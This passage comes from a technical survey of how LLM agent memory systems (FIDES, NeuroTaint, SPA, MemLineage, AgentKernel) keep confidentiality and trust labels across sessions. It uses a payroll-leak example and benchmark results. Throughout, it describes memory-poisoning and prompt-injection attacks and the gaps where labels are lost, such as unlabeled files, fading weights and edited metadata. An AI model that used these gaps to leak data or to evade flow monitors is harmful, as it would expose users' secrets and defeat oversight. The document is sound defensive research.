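A note that draws on payroll data therefore gets the payroll label, and if the agent reads the note later in the same run, the label comes back with it. But when the run finishes, the planning loop returns only the answer and the answer's label. A later run could start with Monday's τ if some program had saved it, but the paper doesn't describe a program that saves it.

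The software that Costa and colleagues tested wraps each tool in a function that labels data as the tool reads it, and doesn't rely on stored labels. This works when the label can be worked out from the data itself. An email, for instance, lists its sender and recipients, who are its natural readers, but a note that says "packaging can go up to 9,000" has no such list.

Microsoft has since released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) defines the context label as covering everything the model has read "so far in this run". The release has three confidentiality levels: public, private and user identity. Microsoft's documentation describes labels on messages, tool results and variables, but doesn't mention saving the labels with files or long-term memory.

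If the developer hasn't labeled the tool that opens notes, Tuesday's agent would receive the payroll note as public data. The announcement and the documentation differ on whether unlabeled data counts as trusted, but it counts as public in both, so the confidentiality check would allow the email. If the data counts as untrusted and the email tool doesn't accept untrusted data, the framework would block the email, but it would also block the email after the agent read any other unlabeled note.

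A developer can prevent the leak with the existing settings. The simplest way is to let the note-writing tool run only while the context is public, but the framework would then block Monday's note and the agent would have no record of the budget. The developer could instead add a second tool for private notes and mark everything it returns as private, which is equivalent to the separate folder for sensitive notes described earlier.

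The developer could also write a tool that saves the context label with each note and restores it on reading. The framework already lets a tool choose a label for each item it returns. In Microsoft's example, a tool marks a GitHub issue as public or private depending on the repository. The agent store SPA has this built in and returns each value with its label.

Microsoft's framework can also save a whole session and resume it later. That wouldn't help on Tuesday, even if resuming the session restored its labels, because the supplier's question arrived in a new session.

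### How NeuroTaint saves its labels

NeuroTaint is an auditing tool that records what an agent does and then looks for data that went from a source to a sink. Unlike labels in the other systems, each NeuroTaint label identifies the event that the data came from and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. It has no tag such as "payroll" and no list of permitted readers.

NeuroTaint also builds a graph of the agent's tool calls. Each node is a call, with its arguments, labels and session, and an edge connects two calls if data may have passed from one to the other. The labels and the graph survive the end of a session as follows:

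1. When the agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint saves the content's labels in the entry's metadata, under the key `_nt_taint`.
2. When the session ends, NeuroTaint saves the graph and its list of labels to disk.
3. When the next session starts, it loads them again.
4. When the agent retrieves the entry, NeuroTaint restores the labels from the metadata and connects the retrieval to the original source.

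The metadata is useful only if nobody tampers with it. Cai and colleagues don't describe a signature that would reveal a change, whereas MemLineage and AgentKernel, two other systems for agent memory, sign their labels.

Retrieving an entry doesn't raise an alarm. NeuroTaint waits until the agent calls a sink, such as a tool that sends an email, and then looks for evidence that the source affected the call. It goes through these checks in order:

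- **An exact marker:** NeuroTaint adds a unique code to the source text where it can, and checks whether the code appears in the sink.
- **Shared wording:** it divides the length of the longest sequence the two texts have in common by the length of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
- **Similar meaning:** it converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar the lists are. The threshold is normally 0.60, but 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
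- **Similar meaning in part of the source:** it compares the sink with short sections of a long document.
- **Influence on the decision:** if the other checks find nothing, a language model judges whether the agent would have made the same call if neutral text had replaced the source.

Waiting for the sink should reduce label creep. If an agent opens the payroll note and then emails someone about the coffee machine, FIDES would treat the email as payroll data, while NeuroTaint should find no connection between the email and the note.

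But NeuroTaint can miss a real leak. Suppose Tuesday's email mentions only the packaging budget of 9,000, which isn't in the payroll file. The comparisons of wording and meaning might well fail to link the figure to the file, leaving only the language model's judgment. A label based on joins would still cover the figure, because the agent had read the payroll file before calculating it.

### The forecast in Mem0

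Cai and colleagues illustrate this with Mem0, an open-source memory system for agents:

1. On day 1, an attacker gets the agent to store a confidential document in memory. It forecasts that revenue from "Project Atlas" will be $84.6 million and that profit margins will come under pressure.
2. NeuroTaint labels the entry and saves its graph, and the session ends.
3. On day 4, a user asks the agent for an operations report. NeuroTaint loads its graph, the agent retrieves the forecast, and NeuroTaint restores the label.
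4. The agent writes a report that includes the $84.6 million and the pressure on margins. Writing a report is a sink, so NeuroTaint now runs its checks, finds the forecast in the report and traces it back to day 1.

In Cai and colleagues' test, FIDES misses this flow because it has only the record from day 4, when the agent retrieved a note and wrote a report.

Whether the report is a leak depends on who reads it. If it goes only to managers who already have the forecast, nothing has leaked. NeuroTaint can't distinguish this case from a leak because its labels don't record who may see the forecast. Cai and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether the report is a leak.

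A much simpler monitor could also have caught the flow without saved labels. NeuroTaint's default policy already lists memory retrieval as a source, along with web searches and email, so the monitor could flag any report written after a memory read. This is the earlier repair of treating every read from the store as a read of secret data. A saved label adds the entry's origin, so a reviewer can distinguish the forecast from a harmless note.

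### TaintBench

To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, data from a source reaches a sink or influences the call to it. In the other half it does neither, although both the source and the sink may appear.

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real flows that a system finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

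| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |
| Flows found on Mem0, out of 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Flows found across sessions or agents, out of 30 | 28 | 5 |

The last row is the best evidence for saving labels, but it combines flows between sessions with flows between agents, so it doesn't give a score for sessions alone. All 30 scenarios also contain a real flow, so a monitor that raised an alarm after every memory read could score 30 out of 30. The row therefore doesn't show how often NeuroTaint raises false alarms over harmless notes from earlier sessions.

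NeuroTaint's recall was lower on Mem0 than on any other framework, but its persistent labels may not be the cause. It missed three flows on Mem0 and only two flows across sessions or agents in the entire benchmark, so at least one of the Mem0 misses didn't cross sessions or agents. Cai and colleagues attribute ten of its 13 total misses to repeated paraphrasing or delayed reuse, which left too little of the original text or meaning to detect.

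FIDES classified 202 of 400 scenarios correctly, about as many as random guessing would. This score probably understates how well it works, because FIDES is designed to block anything that a source might have affected, and many of its false alarms result from that design. On four frameworks (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), it raised no alarm in any of the 80 scenarios, which looks more like a fault in how the researchers connected it than a weakness of its labels. Excluding those four raises its F1 to about 0.58, still far below NeuroTaint's.

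Cai and colleagues built TaintBench and ran FIDES on it, and two of them reviewed the scenarios, though they set the correct answers before comparing the systems. On two benchmarks from other groups, NeuroTaint and FIDES had almost the same F1 scores: 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent, and 0.760 each on ToolEmu. But those benchmarks test whether an agent did something unsafe, not whether data moved from a source to a sink, so they can't confirm the difference on TaintBench.

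A stricter threshold in some scenarios could also have reduced NeuroTaint's false alarms. The paper mentions raising the threshold for similar meaning to 0.95 in "safe-control policies". If these are the policies for scenarios with no flow, as the name suggests, NeuroTaint was less sensitive in the scenarios where any alarm would be false.

In the main results, the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, partly because the stronger model refused some of the attacks before they reached a sink. A stronger model might not prevent the payroll leak, though, because that leak involves no attack for the model to refuse.

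NeuroTaint would report the payroll leak only after the supplier had received the figures. Its audit takes 0.25 seconds per run on average, so it might be fast enough to check an email before the agent sends it, but Cai and colleagues tested it only on completed runs.

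## SPA: an agent store that returns each value with its label

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system that keeps a label with every stored value and restores the label when the agent uses the value again. The system checks all the labels before any tool runs and can block the call. NeuroTaint also saves its labels, and FIDES can also block tool calls. Girrens and Wang test SPA on tasks that take several requests to complete.

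SPA mainly addresses data that comes from an attacker. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details. The invoice lists an attacker's bank account, and on Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice. SPA also tracks secrecy, so its rules apply to the payroll note too.

### One plan for each request

Most agents choose each step after reading the result of the last one. SPA's planner, which is a language model, runs only once for each user request, before any tool does, and has to write the complete plan. A plan can contain six kinds of step:

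- **retrieve** loads a stored value
- **tool** calls a tool, and is the only step that can change anything outside the agent
- **q-llm** gives data to a second language model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format
- **display** shows something to the user
- **condition** runs one of two branches
- **loop** repeats some steps for each item in a list

A step can refer to earlier results by name, but the plan can't do arithmetic or assemble text itself. Calculations have to go through a tool or the second model, so a reader can see from the plan alone which results each step uses.

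A checker then works out the label of every result in the plan. If any tool call would break a policy, SPA refuses the whole plan and the request fails. The planner doesn't get the reason or a second attempt, because it might otherwise keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed.

The checker reads only the plan and the labels, not the values, so its decision can't reveal whether payroll is 300,000 or 500,000.

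### Value, label and description

When a plan has run successfully, SPA stores each result that came from a tool or the second model. It keeps three parts separately, under the same reference:

| Part | Symbol | Example | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Σ_ω | 9,000 | the program that runs the plan |
| Label | Σ_λ | {payroll}, trusted | the checker |
| Description | Σ_α | "monthly packaging budget", a number, from Monday's request | the planner |

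Before any tool runs, the planner describes what each result will mean, so its descriptions can't contain anything the agent later reads in the payroll file.

SPA's planner can search the descriptions of all stored values without seeing any secret values, and pick the one it needs. On IFDB, by contrast, an agent can't find a payroll note until it adds the payroll tag to its own label.

The planner mustn't see the values, because anything it types directly into a plan gets the label of the user's request, λ_q. If Tuesday's planner could see the 9,000, it could type that number into an email, and the number would lose its payroll tag.

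Secrets that a user types cause a similar problem, although Girrens and Wang don't discuss it. The planner sees earlier requests from the same session. If the manager writes "Payroll is 412,000, so what can we spend on packaging?", the planner could later copy the figure into an email. SPA's algorithm uses the same label λ_q for every request in a session, so whoever sets up the agent could prevent this only by labeling all requests as payroll data.

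### The rules for labels

Each SPA label is a pair, with a sensitivity label C and an integrity label I. When a result depends on two inputs, SPA combines their labels like this:

(C₁, I₁) ⊔ (C₂, I₂) = (C₁ ⊔ C₂, I₁ ⊓ I₂)

The sensitivity part is the ordinary join. The trust part uses ⊓, which works in the opposite direction, so the result is no more trusted than the less trusted input.

SPA also keeps a label called pc, for "program counter", which covers the decisions that led to a step. It starts as λ_q, and inside a condition or loop, SPA joins pc with the label of the data the decision depends on.

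When a plan retrieves a stored value α and names it x, the rule is

λ(x) ← Σ_λ(α) ⊔ pc

so x gets the stored label plus any restrictions from pc. If α has no stored label, the checker refuses the plan. This is safer than counting unlabeled data as public, as Microsoft's release of FIDES does.

For every other step, let λ_eff be the join of pc and the labels of all the step's inputs. A result from the second model gets the label λ_eff, so a summary of a secret document is as secret as the document. For a tool f, the checker first tests

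C(λ_eff) ⊑ C_in(f) and I_in(f) ⊑ I(λ_eff)

Here C_in(f) is the most secret data that the tool may receive, and I_in(f) is the lowest integrity it accepts. If both tests pass, the tool's result gets the label

λ(x) ← λ_eff ⊔ λ_out(f)

The preset label λ_out(f) covers sensitivity that doesn't come from the inputs. For example, a tool that reads the payroll file returns secret data even if the request contained nothing secret.

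The pc label covers leaks through decisions, which TaintDroid and FIDES miss. If a plan emails "yes" to the supplier only when payroll is above 400,000, pc includes {payroll} in both branches, so the checker blocks the email.

### The payroll example in two requests

Suppose the tool `read_payroll` has the preset label {payroll}, and `send_email` may receive only data labeled {}. Only the manager uses the display, so it may show payroll data. Both requests have the label {}, and everything is trusted, so only the sensitivity labels matter.

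| Day | Step | Label of the inputs (λ_eff) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Call `read_payroll` | {} | allowed; result gets {payroll} |
| Monday | Second model calculates the budget | {payroll} | result gets {payroll} |
| Monday | Display the budget | {payroll} | allowed |
| Tuesday | Retrieve the budget | – | value gets {payroll} ⊔ {} = {payroll} |
| Tuesday | Second model writes a reply | {payroll} | result gets {payroll} |
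| Tuesday | Call `send_email` | {payroll} | refused, because {payroll} ⊑ {} is false |

The check comes before execution, so on Tuesday nothing runs at all, not even the retrieval.

SPA labels each value separately, as FIDES does with its variables. A harmless note stored on Monday would therefore have had an empty label if no step had used payroll data to produce it.

The tool policies are less precise. Each tool has one limit on what it may receive, so a policy can't allow `send_email` to send payroll data to the accountant but block it from sending the same data to the supplier. The company would need a second email tool that can write only to the accountant. A general tool for reading files gives the payroll file and a public price list the same preset label, so the payroll file has its own tool in this example.

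### When data leaves the store and comes back

SPA saves labels only for values in its own store, but an agent may also have tools that write ordinary files. Suppose that `write_file` is allowed to receive payroll data because the file stays on the company's server, and that `read_file` has the preset label {}.

1. On Monday, the plan gives the budget to `write_file`. The checker allows this and labels the tool's reply {payroll}, but the file itself gets no label.
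2. On Tuesday, the planner types the file's name into a new plan and calls `read_file`. The name has the label {}.
3. The contents get {} ⊔ {} = {}, which is the label of the request joined with the preset label of `read_file`.
4. The plan emails the contents to the supplier, and the checker allows it.

This leak is an inference from the rules, and Girrens and Wang don't report it. Their appendices include the planner's instructions and show how the store divides each value, but don't mention labels on files that tools write. The instructions tell the planner to retrieve a stored value instead of calling a tool to get the same data again. That should make the leak less common, but the checker doesn't enforce the instruction.

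The label can survive if `write_file` returns the file's location and Tuesday's plan retrieves that location from the store. The location has the label {payroll}, so whatever `read_file` returns gets that label too. The protection depends on whether the planner retrieves the location or types it.

*Tether* handles this case better because it labels the file itself. Sistla and colleagues run each command in a temporary copy of the file system and trace which files it reads and writes. SPA has only the tool's name, its inputs and its preset policy, so it can't detect when two tools use the same file.

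A careful choice of policies can close the gap. For every tool w that writes to a place and every tool r that reads from it, the company can require

C_in(w) ⊑ C_out(r)

where C_out(r) is the sensitivity part of the reading tool's preset label. Anything that w may write is then no more secret than the label that r gives it. But if `write_file` may receive payroll data, everything that `read_file` returns must have the payroll tag, including the public price list. The company could instead forbid `write_file` from receiving payroll data, so that the agent has to keep such data in SPA's store.

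Girrens and Wang assume that these policies are correct. They warn that a wrong policy can let unsafe plans through, and suggest automated checking of policies as future work.

### Splitting AgentDojo tasks into several requests

AgentDojo normally gives an agent each task in a single request and then resets its memory, so it can't test stored data. Girrens and Wang therefore built a new version, AgentDojo-MQ, from its 97 tasks. They drew a graph for each task showing which results later steps need, and a program used the graph to split the task into two to five requests. GPT-5.4 worded the requests, and the researchers reviewed them.

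In one task, the user asks the agent to find a networking event in a calendar and later asks for the email addresses of the people invited. The agent should retrieve the event it found earlier instead of searching the calendar again.

The tests compared SPA with and without flow control (the label checks), using GPT-5.4 nano for both the planner and the second model. A third version had no flow control and also showed the stored values to the planner. Each version did the 97 tasks once without attacks, and did 949 runs with malicious instructions planted in the tools' output.

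| | Flow control | No flow control | No flow control, values visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 35.3% | 62.5% | 65.9% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 33.7% | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| Successful attacks | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Stored result retrieved, scorable cases | 89.9% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| Stored result retrieved, all cases | 73.4% | 80.1% | 76.1% |

A case is scorable if the earlier request stored a result that the later one could use. With flow control, 19.4% of cases weren't scorable, compared with 16.8% without it. Most retrieval failures therefore happened because the earlier request hadn't stored a usable result.

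These figures suggest that descriptions are usually enough for the planner to find what it needs. Showing it the values raised task completion by only 3.4 percentage points overall. Completion rose from 56.2% to 81.3% on banking tasks but fell from 70% to 50% on travel tasks, of which there were only 20. When the planner could see the values, it sometimes copied them into the plan, so the retrieval score for that version is too low.

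However, an agent can retrieve a result without completing the task. With flow control on, the checker refused the plan in about 45% of runs. The completion rates in the table give more weight to groups of tasks with more attack runs, but the drop is almost the same when every task counts equally, from 60.8% to 33.0%.

SPA has another mode, in which the planner doesn't see the descriptions of the installed tools. The planner invents the tools it needs, and SPA then tries to match them to real ones. About three quarters of these runs failed at the matching stage, so they provide little evidence about labels.

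### What the attacks tested

The attack results are weak evidence that SPA's labels stop attacks, because hardly any attacks succeeded without them. The rates of 0.3% and 0.2% amount to about three and two of the 949 runs. In two of the runs with flow control, AgentDojo counted the attack as successful although SPA had refused the plan. Even when the planner could see stored values, only about six attacks succeeded.

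Girrens and Wang say that the attack "only weakly exercises delayed memory poisoning" because AgentDojo's designers didn't write it to exploit stored data. They also didn't test an ordinary agent that plans as it goes, so the results don't show how much of the protection came from planning in advance and how much from the model ignoring the malicious instructions.

Recent models can resist some of AgentDojo's attacks without any defense. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on a gateway that authorizes agents' tool calls, tested two current models on 20 combinations of a banking task and an attack. No attack succeeded on either model, even with the gateway switched off. The paper used a different AgentDojo attack from Girrens and Wang's, but its results show why a low attack success rate alone is poor evidence that a defense works.

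SPA's labels had a slightly clearer success on the original AgentDojo tasks, which have one request each. Without flow control, four of 949 attacks succeeded, all on the same banking task. Malicious text passed through the second model into tools that should have received only trusted data. Three attacks transferred money and one changed a password. With flow control on, SPA blocked all four, but this test didn't involve stored data.

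Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested stored data more directly in *PerMIT*. Their attack, from the Trojan Hippo benchmark, plants malicious text through one tool call and triggers it in a later session. They observed no successful attacks when a language model checked untrusted data before use. An attack of this kind would be a better test of SPA's store, though it would still test integrity and not secrecy.

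AgentDojo-MQ also clears the store after each task. The test therefore shows that labels can pass from one request to the next within a session, but not that they survive a restart or a backup.

### The cost comes mostly from integrity labels

The fall from 62.5% to 35.3% is a poor estimate of the drop that sensitivity labels would cause. Girrens and Wang attribute it mainly to integrity checks, which block untrusted data from reaching tools that require trusted data. Many ordinary tasks involve passing untrusted data to these tools. For example, to pay a legitimate invoice, an agent has to take the account number from a document that someone else wrote.

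The paper doesn't report how many plans SPA refused because of secrecy alone. Someone could measure this by giving all data the same integrity label, so that only the secrecy checks can fail. In a company where most requests don't involve payroll or medical data, SPA might refuse far fewer plans, depending on how many stored values have payroll or medical tags and how often the agent sends anything outside the company.

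SPA cannot raise a value's integrity after someone has checked it, and none of its rules removes a sensitivity tag. If the manager wants to tell the supplier the packaging budget, someone has to send it without SPA or change the tool's policy.

PerMIT lets a person or a second model approve untrusted data before the agent uses it in a sensitive tool. The approver sees the exact value, where it came from and what the user asked for. The agent could then pay the legitimate invoice, provided the approver recognises the right account number.

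However, PerMIT's approvals are too broad for secrets. An approval covers one exact value and one tool, regardless of the tool's other inputs, such as the recipient of an email. The agent can reuse the approval without asking again. If the manager approves sending the payroll total to the accountant, the agent could later use the same tool to send the same text to the supplier.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) instead limits each approval to a single call with all its inputs. When APPA refuses a call, it lists ways to proceed, such as asking for approval or removing the secret parts with a trusted program. An approval doesn't change any labels. If SPA worked this way, the manager could approve emailing the packaging budget to the supplier, but the stored budget would keep its payroll tag and the agent would have to ask again before sending it to anyone else.

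## MemLineage and AgentKernel: labels on memories that a model has rewritten

SPA returns exactly the value it stored, so the saved label still applies. In many agent memories, a language model instead rewrites what the agent has seen into shorter entries, and the program stores only those. This rewriting is called consolidation.

In the payroll example, Monday's note was "Payroll is 412,000 a month, so packaging can go up to 9,000." Overnight, a model might combine it with notes about suppliers and produce "Packaging budget: up to 9,000 a month. Boxes usually come from the same supplier." Because this entry is new text, it has no {payroll} tag unless a program determines that it needs one.

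### A web page that turns into the user's habit

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines this loss for integrity labels. Provenance is the record of where data came from. In the paper's tests, an agent reads something from an untrusted source during one task, and a model consolidates it into memory. During a second task, the agent retrieves the entry and may take a risky action, such as making a purchase. After consolidation, a suggestion from a web page often looked like the user's usual way of working. The entry no longer contained the wording that might have raised suspicion or any sign that the idea came from outside.

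Six small open models wrote the memories. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote them, the agent took the unauthorized action in 93% of the synthetic cases and 49% of the cases adapted from AgentDojo. Entries lost their source more often than attacks succeeded. In the AgentDojo cases, 96–100% of entries presented outside content as the user's history or something similar, even for models with few successful attacks.

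These models are much weaker than current ones, and the prompt used to write these entries didn't ask them to track sources. A better model with a better prompt would probably lose the source less often, but a label is still a weak safeguard if it depends on how a model phrases a summary.

Checking the text afterwards didn't work well either. A content filter reduced successful attacks on the synthetic cases from 93% to 20%, but it also blocked half of the legitimate actions. On a second set with more indirect wording, it blocked nothing.

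Xu and colleagues therefore keep the source in separate fields that the model can't write. Their rule is that rewriting must never raise the authority of a claim. If q is a claim in a memory entry, then

authority(q) ≤ the lowest authority of any source that supports q

The only exception is an approval that the platform itself recorded for the same user, action and target. Before a tool runs, a gate compares the authority of the relevant memories with the risk of the action. Outside content has enough authority for a lookup, but a purchase requires a memory that the user has confirmed.

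With this gate, none of the tested attacks succeeded, and the agent could still carry out actions the user had confirmed. The attacks' failure mostly follows from the rule, since an entry from a web page can never count as confirmed. It also depends on the platform having recorded every source correctly.

The rule has a direct counterpart for secrecy, although the paper doesn't cover it:

label(q) ⊒ the join of the labels of all sources that support q

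The packaging budget would then keep the label {payroll} through any number of rewrites. The gate would be harder to adapt because it identifies which memories support an action by matching things like account numbers, web addresses and file names. An email that mentions "roughly nine thousand for packaging" contains nothing the gate can match.

### The intermediary's trust level or the origin's

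A label can also get lost when data passes through something the agent trusts. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) tests this with Nous, a memory that stores probabilities instead of notes. For example, Nous might store a 90% probability that a project uses one database product and a 10% probability that it uses another. Each new claim shifts these probabilities according to r, the reliability of its source.

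When there are two possible answers, a claim multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by r/(1 − r). If r is 0.9, the odds go up ninefold. If r is 0.2, they fall to a quarter of what they were, so repeating a claim from a poor source further lowers the odds Nous assigns to that answer.

In simulations, four trusted claims supported the true answer, and an attacker added up to 50 copies of a false claim through a channel with a reliability of 0.2. The attack never succeeded in 400 trials per setting. A memory that kept only the latest claim always ended up with the false answer.

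Then the attacker sent the same false claims through a trusted tool that had taken in outside data. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time when the tool's output got the tool's own trust level, and 0% of the time when it kept the trust level of the original source. The memory and the arithmetic were the same in both runs, so the label caused the whole difference.

The 0% shows only what a correct label would achieve, because Singh assigned the trust levels by hand and didn't build the tracking needed to carry them through the tool. Accuracy on conflicting claims fell from 100% to 54% when the true correction arrived through a channel with a low reliability of 0.3.

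The probabilities don't apply to secrecy, because four public notes can't make a payroll figure less secret, even though they can outweigh one unreliable note about a database. The choice between the two labels still matters. If a trusted summarizing tool reads the payroll file and its output gets the tool's usual label, {}, the file's secrecy tag is lost after one step.

### How MemLineage records an entry's ancestors

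To keep the origin's label, a memory needs a record of what each entry came from. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a memory that has one. Each entry contains:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Content | the text of the entry |
| Writer | the user, an agent, a tool or an outside source |
| Parents | the earlier entries that the model had in front of it |
| Weights | a number from 0 to 1 for each parent's influence |
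| Trust level | 0 to 3, where a higher number is less safe |
| Fingerprints | hashes of the original source data and of the model's context |
| Time and a random number | to make the entry unique |
| Signature | covers all the other fields |

(A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data does.)

Level 0 means trusted and level 3 means that the content came from outside. Levels 1 and 2 are for entries that a model derived from trusted and untrusted material. When the agent saves a new entry c, MemLineage looks at its parents and calculates

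trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents p with weight(p, c) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Suppose the agent summarizes a supplier's document, which has level 3, and the weight is 0.9. With τ = 0.3, the summary also gets level 3. If the agent later writes a shorter version of the summary with a weight of 0.6, that version gets level 3 too. The same thing happens at each further step, so an untrusted label reaches the end of any chain in which every weight is above τ. Ouyang and Hou prove this by induction on the length of the chain.

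Before the agent uses a sensitive tool, such as one that sends money or email, MemLineage checks the labels of the memories that influenced the call. It can block the call, ask the user, or replace an untrusted value with one from a trusted source. The agent can still read untrusted memories and use them to answer questions.

The weights can be set in three ways. The simplest gives a weight of 1 to every entry the agent had just retrieved. Another uses a second language model to score how much each parent influenced the new text. The third takes the weights from attention values inside the agent's model, which requires access to that model. The paper has no results for this third method.

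### What the signature prevents

Suppose the payroll note is in a database with the label {payroll}, and someone who can edit the database changes the label to {}. NeuroTaint stores its labels as ordinary metadata, so the next session would load the changed label and use it.

MemLineage uses the writer's private key to sign each entry's content and label together, and it checks the signature against the matching public key on every read. If someone edits the label, the signature no longer matches, and MemLineage discards the entry before the model sees it. Someone without a key could still destroy a sensitive entry by damaging it, but they couldn't make it look public or forge a new entry.

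Signatures on individual entries can't show that an entry is missing, so MemLineage also adds each entry's hash to an append-only log. Deleting an entry adds a deletion record to the log and leaves the original hash in place.

The signature doesn't prove that the label is right. If the agent's software fails to notice that a summary came from the payroll file, it signs the summary with an empty label, and the signature is still valid. An attacker who controls the program that holds the keys can sign anything, but Ouyang and Hou exclude that case.

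All of this also applies to secrecy, because a signature protects a label whether it contains a trust level or a set of tags.

### Tests with scripts and with real models

The main experiment uses a scripted agent instead of a language model. It compares three versions of the memory against three kinds of attack on stored data:

| | Outsider's entry without a recognised signature | Entry saved through the agent's normal route | Outside text that the agent summarized first |
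|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | attack succeeds | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
| Signatures only | blocked | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
| Signatures and parents | blocked | blocked | blocked |

In the last column, the agent wrote and signed the summary itself, so checking signatures doesn't help. Only the record of parents connects the summary to the outside text. Four ordinary workflows ran without being wrongly refused.

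Because everything is scripted, each cell is a single fixed outcome, not a success rate. The experiment confirms that the parts work together as designed, but it provides little evidence of how often a real agent would attempt the harmful action or how well a real model would judge the weights.

A smaller test used real models over two sessions. In the first session, the agent summarized an outside document into memory. In the second, it received only the summary and could send an email.

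| Model | Harmful emails, no defense | Harmful emails, MemLineage |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.3-codex | 25% of 20 trials | 0% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 20% of 10 trials | 0% |
| gpt-5.2 | 0% | 0% |

This is a small but direct test of a label that survives from one session to the next. For gpt-5.3-codex, the 95% intervals overlapped, at 11–47% without a defense and 0–16% with MemLineage.

Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking tasks from AgentDojo with an agent set up to trust instructions in tool output. Attacks succeeded in all six without a defense and in none with MemLineage. But AgentDojo has no lasting memory, and the researchers supplied the trusted values from the benchmark's answers, so the experiment tests the final check more than the stored labels.

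The overhead is small. These are median times on one processor core:

| Operation | Time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Save an entry | 214 |
| Check one entry on reading | 82 |
| Check and mark eight retrieved entries | 718 |
| Work out a label from eight parents | 1.0 |
| Check a tool call | 0.7 |

Saving one entry and reading eight takes less than a millisecond in total, compared with hundreds of milliseconds for a typical call to a language model. Most of the reading time goes to checking signatures, and calculating the labels takes almost no time. These figures don't include the second language model, which adds a model call to every save if a developer uses it to judge the weights.

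### When a label fades along the way

The threshold τ makes labels more selective, but it can also lose them. Ouyang and Hou tried a set of weights that starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each rewrite, as it might if the judging model became less certain:

| Rewrite | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With τ = 0.3, the untrusted label passes through four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. By default, an entry with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted, so the fifth version doesn't end up with an unknown label. It gets the safest one. A threshold that looks fine after one rewrite can be too high for a memory that a model consolidates every night. (The researchers chose these weights, so real ones may shrink faster or not at all.)

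A label can also disappear because the software never records the parent. The MemLineage software normally takes the parents from the agent's most recent retrieval. Suppose the agent retrieves the payroll note, then a note about suppliers, and then saves a summary of both. Unless the calling program lists the parents itself, the software seems to record only the supplier note as a parent, even though the payroll note is still in the model's context.

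Developers can choose stricter settings, one of which refuses any sensitive action that relies on a memory without parents. In the paper's analysis, this setting stopped one of the four ordinary workflows, the one in which the user had stored an instruction directly.

Leaking private memories is outside the paper's scope, but the rule is easy to rewrite for sensitivity labels:

label(c) = the union of label(p) over parents p with weight(p, c) > τ

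The proof still works if it is applied to each tag separately. The weights are a much bigger problem, because they measure influence, not how much a text reveals. A two-page weekly summary might take 3% of its content from the payroll note and still contain the exact total. With τ = 0.3, the summary would be labeled public. The judging model also receives only the first 2,000 bytes of each parent, so it would miss a salary table further down.

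For secrecy, it is safer to apply the simple method, which gives every parent a weight of 1, to everything in the model's context. But then the note about the coffee machine gets the label {payroll} again.

### AgentKernel: one label for each entry

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. AgentKernel is a design for a software layer between agents and everything they use, including language models, tools and storage. Its labels cover both secrecy and integrity, marking each piece of data as public or secret, and as trusted or untrusted.

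The simplest way to label memories is to give every memory from a session the join of all the labels in that session. Zou and colleagues accept that this never produces a label that is too weak, but they consider it unusable because one private email and one web page would make every memory from the session both secret and untrusted.

AgentKernel instead labels each entry by the sources that support it:

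1. Divide the session into segments, each from one known source.
2. Have a model propose entries to remember.
3. For each entry, find the segments that actually support it.
4. Search for the least restrictive label whose sources are still enough to support the entry, allowing a small loss of accuracy up to a limit λ.
5. If several labels qualify and none is less restrictive than another, keep them all.

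Suppose a session contains a private email with the payroll figures, which is secret and trusted. It also contains the company's own price list, which is public and trusted, and a supplier's web page, which is public and untrusted. The model proposes four entries:

| Entry | Supported by | Label from the session | Label for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes cost 0.40 each | price list | secret, untrusted | public, trusted |
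| The supplier delivers on Fridays | web page | secret, untrusted | public, untrusted |
| Packaging can go up to 9,000 a month | email | secret, untrusted | secret, trusted |
| The monthly budget buys 22,500 boxes | email and price list | secret, untrusted | secret, trusted |

The agent couldn't email any of these to the supplier under the session's label, but it could send the first two if each entry had its own label. The number of boxes stays secret because anyone who knows the price can multiply it by 22,500 and get the budget.

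The fifth step matters when an entry has more than one possible source. If the private email also mentions Friday deliveries, either source is enough to support the entry, but the email would give it the label "secret, trusted" and the web page would give it "public, untrusted". Neither label is less restrictive in both respects, so AgentKernel keeps both. Zou and colleagues don't explain which one a later check should use. For an email to the supplier, the public label seems reasonable, since the supplier published the fact.

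Even if every step works, the entry's wording or the choice of what to remember may reflect the payroll email, which the model had read before writing the entry. Showing that public sources could support the entry doesn't rule this out. A more careful method would have a model write the entry again from the public sources alone and store that version.

The allowance λ is also risky for secrecy. If the entry were "Boxes cost 0.40 each, and the budget is 9,000", the price list would support most of it. With a generous λ, the entry could be accepted with a public label even though it contains the budget.

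### When the segments are wrong

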